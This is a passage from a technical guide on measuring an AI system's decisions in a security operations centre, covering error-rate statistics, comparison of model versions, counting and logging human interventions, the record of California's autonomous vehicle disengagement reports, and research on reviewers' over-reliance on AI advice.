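where g is the group rate and s is the standard deviation of the underlying rates. If those rates typically vary by six percentage points around 12%, m is about 28. If they vary by 12 points, m is about 6 and the estimate for servers is 26%. With only four use cases, a SOC can't estimate s well, so the choice between 19.5% and 26% is largely a matter of judgement.

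Partial pooling gives more accurate estimates on average across many similar use cases. But it changes the estimates most for use cases with the fewest decisions, which in a SOC are often the high-impact ones. If servers are harder for the system than laptops, partial pooling hides part of the problem that separating them was meant to reveal. The estimate also depends on which use cases are grouped together. Using the 2% miss rate for email as the group rate, with the same m, would lower the server estimate to 14%, although recognising a phishing email is very different from recognising an intruder on a server. A SOC should therefore choose the group before it sees the results and always print the raw count, 6 of 20, beside the adjusted estimate. Partial pooling is most useful for ranking many small groups, such as the 40 detection rules behind server isolation, where the worst observed rates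 are often due to chance.

### Telling a change from chance

In the second example month, the false positive rate fell for all three use cases. To see whether such a fall could be chance, a SOC can calculate an interval for the difference between the two months:

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

| Use case | Month 1 | Month 2 | Fall, in percentage points | 95% interval for the change |
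|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email quarantine | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.02 | Rise of 0.01 to fall of 0.05 |
| Account suspension | 10% | 9% | 1.0 | Rise of 1.0 to fall of 3.0 |
| Server isolation | 20% | 18.9% | 1.1 | Rise of 7 to fall of 9 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of the three improvements is clearly real. The result for accounts is still uncertain despite the 9,500 harmless logins in the second month, because the smaller sample of 950 in the other month limits the precision of the comparison.

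The counts of missed attacks on servers are so small that the SOC needs an exact test, such as Fisher's. If 6 of 20 attacks were missed one month, the difference the next month would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the number missed out of 20 fell to zero or rose to at least 14. To have a four in five chance of detecting a smaller improvement, such as a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 20%, the SOC would need about 290 attacks before the change and 290 after it, or more than two years of data.

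Frequent checking creates false alarms. If a SOC tests six rates every month at the 5% level, chance alone will produce at least one apparent change in about a quarter of the months. Factories have long avoided this by using control charts and acting only when a result is more than three standard errors from its usual level. With six rates, that rule would produce a false alarm about once in five years. For account suspension, with 950 harmless cases a month, the limits would be 7% and 13%. For missed attacks on servers, the lower limit would be below zero, so no improvement could cross it.

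With numbers this small, reading the cases is more useful than running a statistical test on the error rate. An analyst can review six missed attacks in a day or two, and if four of them involved the same backup tool, the SOC has found something to fix.

### Why a new model version breaks the series

All these calculations assume that the same system made every decision. A new version of the underlying model may fix old mistakes and introduce others, so 299 decisions without an error under the old version don't support any claim about the new one. New instructions, data sources or alert thresholds can change the results just as much. The register entry for server isolation already stores the software version with each decision. A SOC should start a new line on the chart whenever the version changes, and ask its vendor for notice of updates to vendor-hosted models.

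Starting again would leave the SOC with almost no evidence about server attacks for months. It can recover some of that evidence by running both versions on the same stored cases. Suppose the old version missed 72 of last year's 240 attacks. The new version catches 30 of those 72 but misses 12 that the old one caught, so it misses 54 in total.

| | New version caught it | New version missed it |
|---|---|---|
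| Old version caught it | 156 | 12 |
| Old version missed it | 30 | 42 |

Both versions faced the same attacks, so only the 42 cases on which they disagree help show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each would be right in about half of these, and a split as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen less than 1% of the time. If the SOC instead treated the results as two separate samples, it could not rule out chance as the explanation for the fall from 30% to 22.5%.

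The SOC has to replay all 240 cases for this to work. If it replayed only the 72 that the old version missed, the new version could not do worse. The system's answers also vary from run to run, so even an unchanged system might look better on those 72, and the SOC should run each version several times. It needs to store the logs that the system could have searched as well as the alert, since a new version may use evidence that the old one ignored. Replaying harmless cases too will show whether the new version catches more attacks only because it isolates more servers.

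## Counting human interventions

In the example month, the system decided to isolate 50 servers and leave 150 connected. Suppose an analyst has to approve every isolation before it happens. Analysts review all 50 proposed isolations and reject 24. They also review 30 of the 150 decisions to leave a server connected, and in one case they isolate the server instead. That makes 80 reviews and 25 interventions.

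A wrong decision is still an error if a person stops it, so the system's error rates stay the same however the SOC counts interventions. But the number of interventions depends on which actions the SOC counts, and someone has to decide that before the month begins.

### Which actions are interventions

A SOC can classify most actions by comparing what the system decided with what happened. If a person caused the two to differ, that person intervened.

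| What the person does | Example | Intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves unchanged | Lets the system isolate the server | No |
| Rejects | Refuses a proposed isolation | Yes |
| Modifies | Blocks the server's outside connections instead of isolating it | Yes |
| Adds an omitted action | Isolates a server that the system left connected | Yes |
| Halts | Stops the system after it has isolated three of twelve servers | Yes |
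| Reverses | Reconnects a harmless server that the system isolated | Yes |

An override is an intervention that replaces the system's decision with a different one. An analyst who halts the system to read the evidence hasn't overridden it yet. She overrides it when she decides to leave the other nine servers connected.

A modification should count as an intervention only if it changes which account or machine the action affects, what the action does, or how long it lasts. Analysts also correct things that don't matter to the outcome. Ontinue's *Cyber Defence Metrics Guide* (2026), a table of SOC metrics from a company that sells outsourced detection and response, includes a field for the time humans spend editing AI-written summaries. That is a reasonable measure of effort, but rewording a summary isn't an intervention.

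Actions that an analyst adds are the easiest to miss, because she has no proposal to reject. She may isolate a server directly in the endpoint software, which may hold no record that an AI system had decided to leave it connected. To find these cases, the SOC has to match every manual isolation with the system's decisions about the same server in the same investigation.

Reversals are easy to overcount. Staff eventually reconnect most isolated servers, including those that were under attack, once they have removed the intruder. A reconnection counts as an intervention only if it corrects the system's decision. Microsoft's security console lets staff undo an isolation whether software or a person ordered it, so a count of undo commands would also include reversals of decisions made by people.

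### Cases that are easy to miscount

Approval requests sometimes expire before anyone answers them. An expired request is neither a review nor an intervention, because nobody examined the proposal. It still looks like a rejection if the software drops the action, or an approval if the software goes ahead. If five of the 24 rejections were really requests that expired overnight, analysts would have rejected 19 of the 45 proposals they reviewed, and the other five would belong in a separate count of unanswered requests.

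Bulk approvals can inflate the number of reviews. Microsoft's console lets an analyst approve or reject several actions of the same type at once. Approving 20 isolations with one click amounts to 20 reviews only if the analyst looked at all 20 cases. If she looked at none of them, the example month would have 60 reviews instead of 80, and the share that led to a change would be 42% instead of 31%.

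When an analyst rejects a batch of decisions at once, each decision counts as an intervention, even if the analyst examined only one, because the rejection changes what happens to every server in the batch. The SOC should record that these interventions came from a single act, and exclude the unexamined decisions when it calculates the share of reviews that led to a change. Similarly, halting the system with nine servers still to isolate counts as nine interventions from one act.

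A rollback, which undoes an automated action, counts as a human intervention only if an analyst orders it. Some software undoes its own actions, for example by reconnecting a server when a dependent service fails, and those rollbacks don't count even though a person wrote the rule. *AI Performance Framework* lists rollback rates among its measures of automation without separating the two kinds, so a SOC that adopts the measure would have to record who or what started each rollback.

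How the SOC should count an escalation depends on whether the system gave a verdict. If the system hands over a case without one, the analyst's decision doesn't replace anything, so the SOC should count a handover. If it escalates an alert as a threat and the analyst clears it, she has changed the verdict, so the SOC should count an intervention. If an analyst tells the system that a server is under planned maintenance and the system then withdraws its own proposal, the SOC should log this as assistance. Otherwise a team could bring its intervention count close to zero by prompting the system to correct itself, without reducing the analysts' work.

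When two people work on one case, the SOC should count decisions instead of people. If an analyst and her manager both reject the same proposed isolation, that counts as one reviewed decision and one intervention. If the analyst rejects it and the manager isolates the server 40 minutes later, that still counts as one intervention because the analyst's rejection left the server connected during that time, even though the final result matches the proposal.

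### The intervention log

The SOC needs to record every high-impact decision as it happens, regardless of which logs the law requires, because nobody can apply these rules from memory a month later. Here is an invented record for one of the 24 rejections.

| Field | Entry | Why the SOC needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and batch | Decision 117, no batch | To join two people's actions on one decision and to spot bulk actions |
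| Use case | Server isolation | To report each use case separately |
| Proposed decision | Isolate the payroll server | To compare with what happened |
| Evidence shown | Endpoint alert, changed files, file-reputation score | To see what the reviewer could have known |
| Reason for review | Approval required | To separate required approvals from random samples and complaints |
| Reviewer | Analyst 14 | To see who reviewed what, and how much |
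| Time of proposal | 02:14 | To measure the wait |
| Time of review | Opened 02:21, decided 02:27 | To tell an examined case from an unopened one |
| Time of execution | None | To tell a rejection from a reversal |
| Outcome | Rejected | To count interventions by type |
| Reason for outcome | Planned maintenance | To find causes that the SOC can fix |
| Later finding | Blank | To record the ground truth when someone establishes it |

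The times affect how an intervention is counted. If the system had isolated the server at 02:15 and the analyst had reconnected it at 02:27, payroll would have been offline for 12 minutes, and the outcome would be a reversal. Ontinue also records when a person approves containment that needs approval, which lets a SOC see how much of a slow response was spent waiting for a person.

"Evidence shown" should be a copy of what was on the reviewer's screen, or a reference to a version that can't change. A file's reputation score may change by the next day, and an analyst who rejected an isolation based on the old score would look careless if judged by the new one. The field should also leave out anything she didn't see, such as a maintenance calendar in another system that she hadn't opened, because it couldn't have informed her decision.

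A fixed list of reasons for intervening makes it possible to count them, and a free-text field captures what the list leaves out. *AI Decision Review Guidelines* suggests categories such as missing context, misread log data and a proposal that would break policy. It also recommends recording how confident the analyst is in her correction and which facts the AI lacked. A SOC could add "right verdict, but the action would do too much damage". An analyst who rejects an isolation for that reason accepts the system's verdict that the server is under attack, so her rejection doesn't indicate a false positive.

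A SOC should also record approvals. The same guidelines call for structured feedback when analysts find a discrepancy or something to improve, but make notes on why they agreed optional. A SOC that logged only disagreements would have 25 records for server isolation and no way to tell whether its analysts had reviewed 25 decisions or 200. Product logs can have a similar gap. Microsoft describes the history in its console as an audit log for actions taken, so it may omit rejected or expired proposals. A SOC should check that its own log includes them.

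The later finding stays blank until someone other than the reviewer establishes what happened. It should never replace the original outcome, because the SOC needs both to check whether its reviewers were right.

### Choosing a denominator

The 25 interventions can be expressed as a share of at least three different totals. Two of these totals come directly from the log: all high-impact decisions, and the high-impact decisions that someone reviewed.

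The other total is the number of decisions that a person could still have changed. A decision counts if someone on duty could see it, had the authority to change it, and had enough time to do so before the harm became serious (the "time to correct" in the register). Suppose an on-call analyst answers isolation proposals around the clock, but nobody watches the decisions to leave servers connected at night. If 40 of the 200 decisions are of this unwatched kind, people could have changed the other 160.

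| Denominator | Decisions | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high-impact decisions | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
| Decisions that someone could still change | 160 | 25 | 16% |
| Reviewed decisions | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Proposals to isolate | 50 | 24 | 48% |

All four percentages are correct. A vendor would probably prefer the 12.5%, which suggests that people rarely need to correct the system. An analyst who answers approval requests at night would recognise the 48%, since she refuses nearly half of them. The 16% comes closest to measuring how often people intervened when they had the chance. The gap between 160 and 200 is worth publishing separately, because the lack of interventions in those 40 decisions doesn't show that anyone was satisfied with the system.

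Review coverage is the share of decisions that someone reviewed. Here it is 80 of 200, or 40%, but that figure combines full coverage of the isolation proposals with 20% coverage of the decisions to leave servers connected. The table below shows what happens when coverage changes but the system's decisions and the rate at which analysts disagree with each kind of decision stay the same.

| What analysts review | Reviews | Interventions | Share of all decisions | Share of reviews |
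|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 decisions to leave connected | 30 | 1 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 50 proposals to isolate | 50 | 24 | 12% | 48% |
| Both, as in the example month | 80 | 25 | 12.5% | 31% |
| All 200 decisions | 200 | 29 | 14.5% | 14.5% |

If a SOC stopped reviewing isolation proposals, its interventions would fall from 25 to one, and a manager who saw only the count might think the system had improved. If it reviewed everything instead, the share of reviews that led to a change would fall from 31% to 14.5%, which also looks like an improvement, even though analysts would have made four more changes.

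The figure of four is a guess based on a single case. One change in 30 reviews is compatible with an underlying rate from 0.6% to 17%, so analysts might change between one and 20 of the 120 unreviewed decisions if they checked them. This range assumes that the SOC chose the 30 at random. If analysts picked the 30 that looked most suspicious, the other 120 probably contain fewer decisions they would change.

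A report therefore has to give the count, the denominator and the coverage together, separately for each kind of decision. For the example month, the full statement is that analysts reviewed all 50 proposals to isolate a server and rejected 24, and that they reviewed 30 of the 150 decisions to leave a server connected and changed one.

### Interventions needed and interventions made

Analysts can intervene unnecessarily or miss an intervention that was needed. In the example month, the system wrongly decided to isolate 36 harmless servers and to leave six attacked ones connected, so 42 of its decisions needed correcting. Analysts changed 25 decisions. Even if all 25 changes were right, at least 17 needed interventions never happened, 12 for harmless servers that analysts let the system isolate and five for attacked servers that stayed connected.

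The SOC knows on the last day of the month how many interventions people made, but how many were needed is an estimate that may change for months, because it depends on ground truth. The estimate also leaves out cases where the server was under attack but a milder action would have been enough.

*Statement 12* of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) tells agencies how to choose measures of success. It lists the "number of times human intervention is needed" as one measure of how well people and AI work together. It doesn't define "needed" or give a denominator for the count, and the phrase has at least three possible meanings.

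- The system couldn't decide and asked for help. In the example month this never happened, so the count is 0.
- The rules required a person's approval. That gives 50.
- The system's decision was wrong. That gives 42.

None of these is 25, the number of interventions people made. The measure appears next to "reaction time when human control is needed", which suggests that the agency was thinking of something like a driver taking over, but an agency could comply by reporting any of the three numbers.

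The rest of the standard partly makes up for this. Statement 12 warns that a single metric can lead to false confidence and requires agencies to choose several that complement each other. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* includes assessing whether human oversight is effective, which can't be judged from a count alone. In June 2026 the agency added rules for AI agents, which act with less supervision. Its *Agentic AI addendum* describes them as "relying on humans to intervene when necessary". The addendum's criteria for evaluating agents include how often they complete their tasks, but neither these nor its criteria for monitoring agents include a count of interventions. The original standard still applies to agents, so the measure that matters most for them remains undefined.

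Metric sets written for SOCs are more specific, but they measure only parts of the problem. *AI Performance Framework* defines a reversal rate, the share of alerts closed by the AI that people later reopen. Ontinue's guide has a similar reopen rate for all closed cases, split by whether AI assisted, and a field that records whether people accepted the AI's suggested severity. Jones, in *Ontinue's Practical SOC Metrics Library*, describes a team that accepts 85% of the AI's suggestions for adding context to a case but only 60% of its suggested verdicts. These figures are illustrative, not measured results, but reporting the two rates separately avoids the problem with pooled rates. Ontinue's *Metrics That Matter* adds an "AI Autonomy Rate", the percentage of alerts that AI agents resolve fully "without requiring human intervention".

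Applied to server isolation, with one alert per decision, the measures give these results.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Times intervention is needed (Digital Transformation Agency) | 0, 42 or 50 | What "needed" means |
| AI Autonomy Rate (Ontinue) | 60%, 75% or 87.5% | Whether an approval is an intervention |
| Acceptance rate (Jones) | 26 of 50, or 52% | Missed attacks, which come with no suggestion to accept |
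| Reversal rate (*AI Performance Framework*) | 1 of 150, or 0.7% | How many of the 150 anyone checked |

The autonomy rate for these 200 decisions is 60%, 75% or 87.5%, depending on whether an intervention means that a person looked at the decision (80), had to approve it (50) or changed it (25). A vendor that counts only changes can therefore advertise 87.5% for a system that needs permission to isolate any server. The reversal rate has a clear formula, but it depends on how many decisions analysts check. They checked 30 of the 150 decisions that didn't need approval and reversed one, or 3.3%. The rate falls to 0.7% only if the 120 decisions nobody checked are included.

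### California's disengagement reports

There is a long public record of a similar count for self-driving cars. For years, California required companies that tested such cars on its roads to report their mileage and how often the car's autonomous mode had disengaged. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* gives the formal definition of a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The state asked only for interventions that were needed, so each company had to judge which of the interventions it had recorded were required for safety.

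Companies counted disengagements differently. According to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*, Nissan left out disengagements at the start or end of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia counted them. Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, listed only those from what it called "planned tests". For 2017, Cruise reported 105 disengagements in 131,671 miles, or 0.8 per 1,000 miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported 0.18 per 1,000 miles. Waymo's cars may well have been better, but readers couldn't tell how much of the gap came from differences in counting.

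The denominator, miles driven, was also a problem because a mile on an empty suburban road isn't the same test as a mile in central San Francisco. Claims Journal (2020) reports warnings against using the figures to compare companies that work in different conditions. Waymo said that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system, and Kyle Vogt of Cruise called the reports "woefully inadequate" for most uses. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) judged that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability, but it still called disengagements "a messy statistic". Companies have an interest in discrediting a public ranking, but the objection is more credible from these two, which were near the top, than it would be from a company at the bottom.

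California tried to improve the reports by asking for more detail. After the 2017 round, eight companies, including Waymo and Cruise, had to clarify vague information, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The reports for 2020 were the first in which the state published whether the driver or the system had started each disengagement, The Robot Report noted. The equivalent distinction in a SOC is whether an analyst rejected a proposal or the system handed over a case, which is much easier to log from the start than to add after years of recording figures without it.

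In April 2026 the state dropped the reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they mixed failures with takeovers for voluntary or routine reasons, and it describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". That is much broader than the formal definition, so even the regulator seems to have ended up understanding the measure differently from its own rules.

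Test drivers' takeovers now count only if they respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. Companies must report the cause from a fixed list, with a description a non-technical reader can follow, and report their miles every month. For cars with no driver, they report immobilisations instead. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines these as stops in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, either in person or remotely.

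Both replacements are clearer than disengagements, but both leave something out. Under the new definition, a stop doesn't count as an immobilisation if a remote assistant gets the car moving by advising it, without driving it, however long it blocked the road. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and any of those stops that ended with advice alone wouldn't count. A SOC should therefore log assistance even though it isn't an intervention.

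The narrower rule for test drivers came at the industry's request, and it has a drawback that would be larger in a SOC. If a car that is working normally misjudges a junction and the driver grabs the wheel, it isn't clear that a "system failure" has occurred. Most of the errors analysts correct are of this kind. For example, an AI system that is running normally processes the evidence and proposes isolating a payroll server because of planned maintenance. A SOC that copied California's new rule would count the night the software crashed and leave out most of the 24 rejections. It would do better to count every intervention and use the reason field to separate the routine ones from the rest.

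## Testing whether human review corrects errors

In the example month, analysts made 25 changes to the system's decisions about servers, rejecting 24 proposed isolations and adding one. Suppose the SOC later learns that 22 of the rejected isolations involved harmless servers and two involved servers under attack, and that the added isolation was right because an intruder was using that server.

| | System alone | After review |
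|---|---|---|
| Harmless servers isolated | 36 of 180 (20%) | 14 of 180 (7.8%) |
| Attacked servers left connected | 6 of 20 (30%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Wrong decisions in total | 42 | 21 |

Review halved the number of wrong decisions but slightly raised the false negative rate, because analysts dismissed two real attacks and found only one that the system had missed. That net increase of one missed attack could easily be chance, but the fall in wrong isolations is too large for that. Analysts kept 22 harmless servers running that month and left one more attacked server connected. If one missed attack does more harm than 22 wrong isolations, the company would have been better off without review.

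None of this is visible in the count of 25 interventions. The share that were right, 23 of 25 or 92%, is more informative, but it needs a comparison. Since 36 of the 50 proposals were wrong, an analyst who rejected 24 of them at random would be right about 17 times, or 72%. With the one added isolation, she would also make 25 interventions, but she would reject about seven of the 14 justified isolations and leave about 12 of the 20 attacked servers connected.

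### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting the system's decision when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Each has its own rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong proposals accepted / wrong proposals reviewed = 14 / 36 = 39%

under-reliance rate = right proposals rejected / right proposals reviewed = 2 / 14 = 14%.

The 95% intervals are wide because there are so few cases: 25% to 55% and 4% to 40%. A SOC has to report both rates, because a reviewer who rejected every automated decision would have an over-reliance rate of zero.

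The denominators should include only reviewed decisions. Suppose that analysts' 30 reviews of decisions to leave a server connected covered only one of the six attacked servers, and that they caught that error. Better reviewers would not have caught the other five errors, because nobody reviewed those decisions, but reviewing more decisions might have.

An analyst who accepts wrong advice may not have relied on it, since she might have made the same mistake alone. To account for this, researchers ask for a judgement before the advice and another after it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, describes this two-stage design as standard in recent work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only cases in which people first disagreed with the advice when calculating how often they accept it.

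*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public experiments, including one in which 258 people planned trips with AI advice. On the cases where the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 47.3% of the time before seeing it and 45.7% of the time afterwards. Most of their errors therefore came from the difficulty of the cases, not from the advice. Final accuracy alone can make over-reliance look much greater than it is.

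### Why the number of interventions falls

Suppose analysts reject 12 proposed isolations the next month, half as many as before. The table gives four possible explanations, each with invented figures that produce 12 rejections.

| | Wrong proposals | Proposals reviewed | Wrong proposals that reviewers accepted | Rejections | Harmless servers isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example month | 36 | 50 of 50 | 14 of 36 (39%) | 24 | 14 |
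| The system improves | 16 | 30 of 30 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 12 | 6 |
| Reviewers are tired or trust the system too much | 36 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 36 (69%) | 12 | 25 |
| The SOC reviews fewer proposals | 36 | 25 of 50 | 7 of 18 (39%) | 12 | 25 |
| Overriding becomes harder | 36 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 36 (69%) | 12 | 25 |

If the system has improved, its error rate before human review falls. If the SOC sends fewer cases to analysts, coverage falls but the over-reliance rate does not change. The SOC can calculate these figures from records it already keeps, although it may have to wait for the ground truth.

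Tired reviewers and a harder override procedure produce the same figures in this table. A SOC can tell which is the cause if analysts record a verdict before they approve or reject each isolation. If they marked 24 servers as harmless but rejected only 12 isolations, they saw the errors and didn't act on them, so the procedure is the likely cause. A sudden drop in rejections on the day a new form was introduced would also suggest this, as would rejections that analysts began but didn't finish.

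*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how making corrections more laborious affected reviewers' decisions. 2,784 crowdworkers checked emissions figures that they were told an AI had extracted from company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. Those with the extra step corrected fewer figures. They let more wrong figures through but also spoiled fewer right ones, and accuracy didn't fall. By analogy, a SOC that required a second signature to reject an isolation would probably see fewer rejections of both mistaken and justified isolations, so fewer attacks would be dismissed. Some extra effort may therefore be worth requiring, but the lower count of rejections wouldn't be evidence that the automated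 system had improved.

Fatigue should show up late in a shift or after a busy hour, whereas excessive trust tends to build over months and also affects rested analysts. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance as the highest of five risks of using language models. One SOC manager said that people start to trust a tool that works and skip a review because it is easier: "And then they skip it again and again". A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. Besides fatigue and habit, they blamed time pressure, lack of expertise, persuasive explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility.

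These are opinions about causes, and the study did not measure how often reviewers missed errors. They still matter because a majority of interviewees thought that language models should lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. How well that policy works depends on how many of the false positives reviewers catch, and in the example month analysts let through 39% of the wrong isolations.

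### A simulation in which more review misses more attacks

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, a paper from September 2026, modelled how review affects both kinds of error. In their simulation, detectors watch the network, individual computers and industrial control equipment. Together they flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless cases. Analysts review a share p of the flags, chosen at random, and the system acts on the rest by itself. Analysts confirm 90% of the real attacks they review and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, so

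attacks acted on = 0.984 × [0.90 × p + (1 − p)]

false alarms acted on = 0.143 × [0.05 × p + (1 − p)].

| Share of flags reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless cases acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Full review removes almost all the wrong actions, but detection drops by nearly nine percentage points. This is because the simulated analysts are assumed to dismiss one real attack in ten, however many they review, so they dismiss more attacks as they review more flags. They can't make up for these losses because they never look at the attacks that the detectors missed. Even perfect analysts could only keep detection at 98.4%. In the example month, by contrast, analysts recovered one missed attack. If they had found two of the five that nobody reviewed, the false negative rate after review would have been 25%, below the system's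 own 30%.

Aljumaily and colleagues also assume that every automatic action succeeds, which favours automation over human review. They acknowledge this, call their parameters illustrative and say that nobody has yet tested the model on data from a real SOC. The simulation therefore shows that review can raise the false negative rate, but it isn't evidence that review does so in practice.

In the simulation, 2% of cases are attacks, so 10,000 cases include 200 attacks. Moving from 12% to full review prevents about 1,170 wrong actions but lets about 17 more attacks through, which is nearly 70 wrong actions prevented for each extra missed attack. In the example month, analysts' rejections prevented wrong actions on 11 harmless servers for each attack they dismissed. A SOC can calculate this ratio from its own cases and decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

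Two of the paper's recommendations don't follow from its formulas. One is that the best amount of review is between none and all. Both formulas are linear in p, so each additional review prevents the same number of wrong actions per missed attack. For any fixed costs, the best choice is therefore to review nothing or as much as analysts have time for. An intermediate amount could be best only because of something the model leaves out, such as accuracy falling as the workload grows.

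Aljumaily and colleagues also expect better results if analysts start with the highest-scoring alerts, but in their model that would make both error rates worse. More of these alerts are real attacks, which analysts can only make worse by dismissing them by mistake, and fewer are false alarms for analysts to remove. When the system will act on anything nobody reviews, analysts do more good by checking its lowest-confidence proposals.

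### Experiments on people who receive AI advice

The simulation's figures for analysts' accuracy are assumptions, and few experiments have produced measurements that could replace them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) states that few studies examine how confidence signals affect analysts' escalation decisions. Thurner and colleagues propose, as future work, comparing senior and junior analysts with and without a language model. Moosmann and colleagues tested real SOC staff, but on alarms rather than an AI system's proposals.

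Experiments on security tasks have mostly used people who are not security analysts. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), participants classified phishing emails and network intrusions with help from a language model. Their results improved overall, but some gave up a correct answer when the model was confidently wrong, and others ignored correct advice because it sounded unsure or was unclear. Confident wording therefore contributes to these mistakes, and a SOC may be able to change how the model words its advice.

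*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tests a different design, an assistant that selects the most relevant evidence for an intrusion alert and shows what counts for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. Thirteen non-experts who used it improved their accuracy by 21.1% and worked 24% faster, which is promising but comes from a very small group. Users can't accept a wrong recommendation if none is given, but they can still rely too heavily on the evidence the assistant selects. Singh and colleagues mention delaying the recommendation as another way to reduce over-reliance, with the drawback that experienced analysts may then distrust good advice.

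Better measurements come from studies of automation bias in other professions. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In two of the experiments that Liu reanalysed, each participant made 24 judgements with AI advice, which was wrong for five of them. One experiment asked people with no special expertise to judge art, and the other asked people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology to judge skin conditions.

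| | Art (244 people) | Dermatology (223 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after seeing it | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Right first answers kept despite wrong advice | 67% | 85% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 31% | 10% |

The dermatology group resisted wrong advice better than the art group but made less use of correct advice. The tasks and participants both differed, so expertise may not fully explain the difference. Within the art group, the people who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was correct. Some of what looks like good judgement in a test of over-reliance is therefore reluctance to change one's mind.

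Military cadets showed a similar pattern. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. In trials where an AI contradicted their first answer, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups rejected a correct recommendation in about 45% of those trials. The researchers suggest that training explains the cadets' lower over-reliance, but they can't prove it, partly because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. If they are right, training against over-reliance can leave under-reliance unchanged.

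The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials in which the AI disagreed, including those in which it was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between participants, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. A SOC should compare its over-reliance rate with figures that, like these, count only cases of wrong advice.

People sometimes have trouble telling good AI advice from bad. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answering low-confidence questions adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Even among experts, AI advice can introduce more errors than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimates across a clinical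 threshold to the AI's side 67 times. These changes corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

A count of the 67 changes alone would not have shown that. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tests different explanations in an assistant for security analysts. It logs "decision reversals", in which a user changes their first judgement after reading the explanation. A SOC that adopted this measure would also have to record whether each reversal made the decision better or worse.

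The larger effects may not apply to a SOC. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks from their own work, as did three of the nine, which found much weaker effects than the other six. Several of those six used crowdworkers who had no stake in the answers and an incentive to finish quickly, although a tired analyst with a long queue has a similar incentive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability, so each SOC needs to test its own reviewers.

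### Planting wrong proposals

The most direct test is to put proposals that the SOC knows are wrong into the review queue and count how many the analysts accept. This would add little for isolations in the example month, because the system already made 36 wrong proposals to isolate a server. Planted proposals are more useful for decisions to leave a server connected, because analysts saw only one real error of that kind all month and the SOC may not learn of others for a long time.

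A test could work as follows.

1. Take stored cases in which the system left an attacked server connected, and change the dates and server names.
2. Mix them with stored cases in which leaving the server connected was right.
3. Present both through the normal review screen, with the evidence that was available at the time.
4. Stop any resulting action before it reaches a live server, and tell the analyst about the test as soon as she decides.
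5. Keep the planted cases out of the month's error rates and intervention counts.

Suppose the SOC plants 20 wrong decisions over three months and analysts accept nine. The over-reliance rate is 45%, with an interval of 26% to 66%. This is far better than an estimate from one real case, but too imprecise to compare individual analysts, who would each see only a few planted cases.

The result depends heavily on which errors the SOC plants. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. The same reviewers would seem to have an over-reliance rate of 18% if tested only on misspelled numbers, and 69% if tested only on errors that required understanding the rules. The SOC can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes from its own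 log, but the log contains only mistakes that somebody found, which are probably the easier ones.

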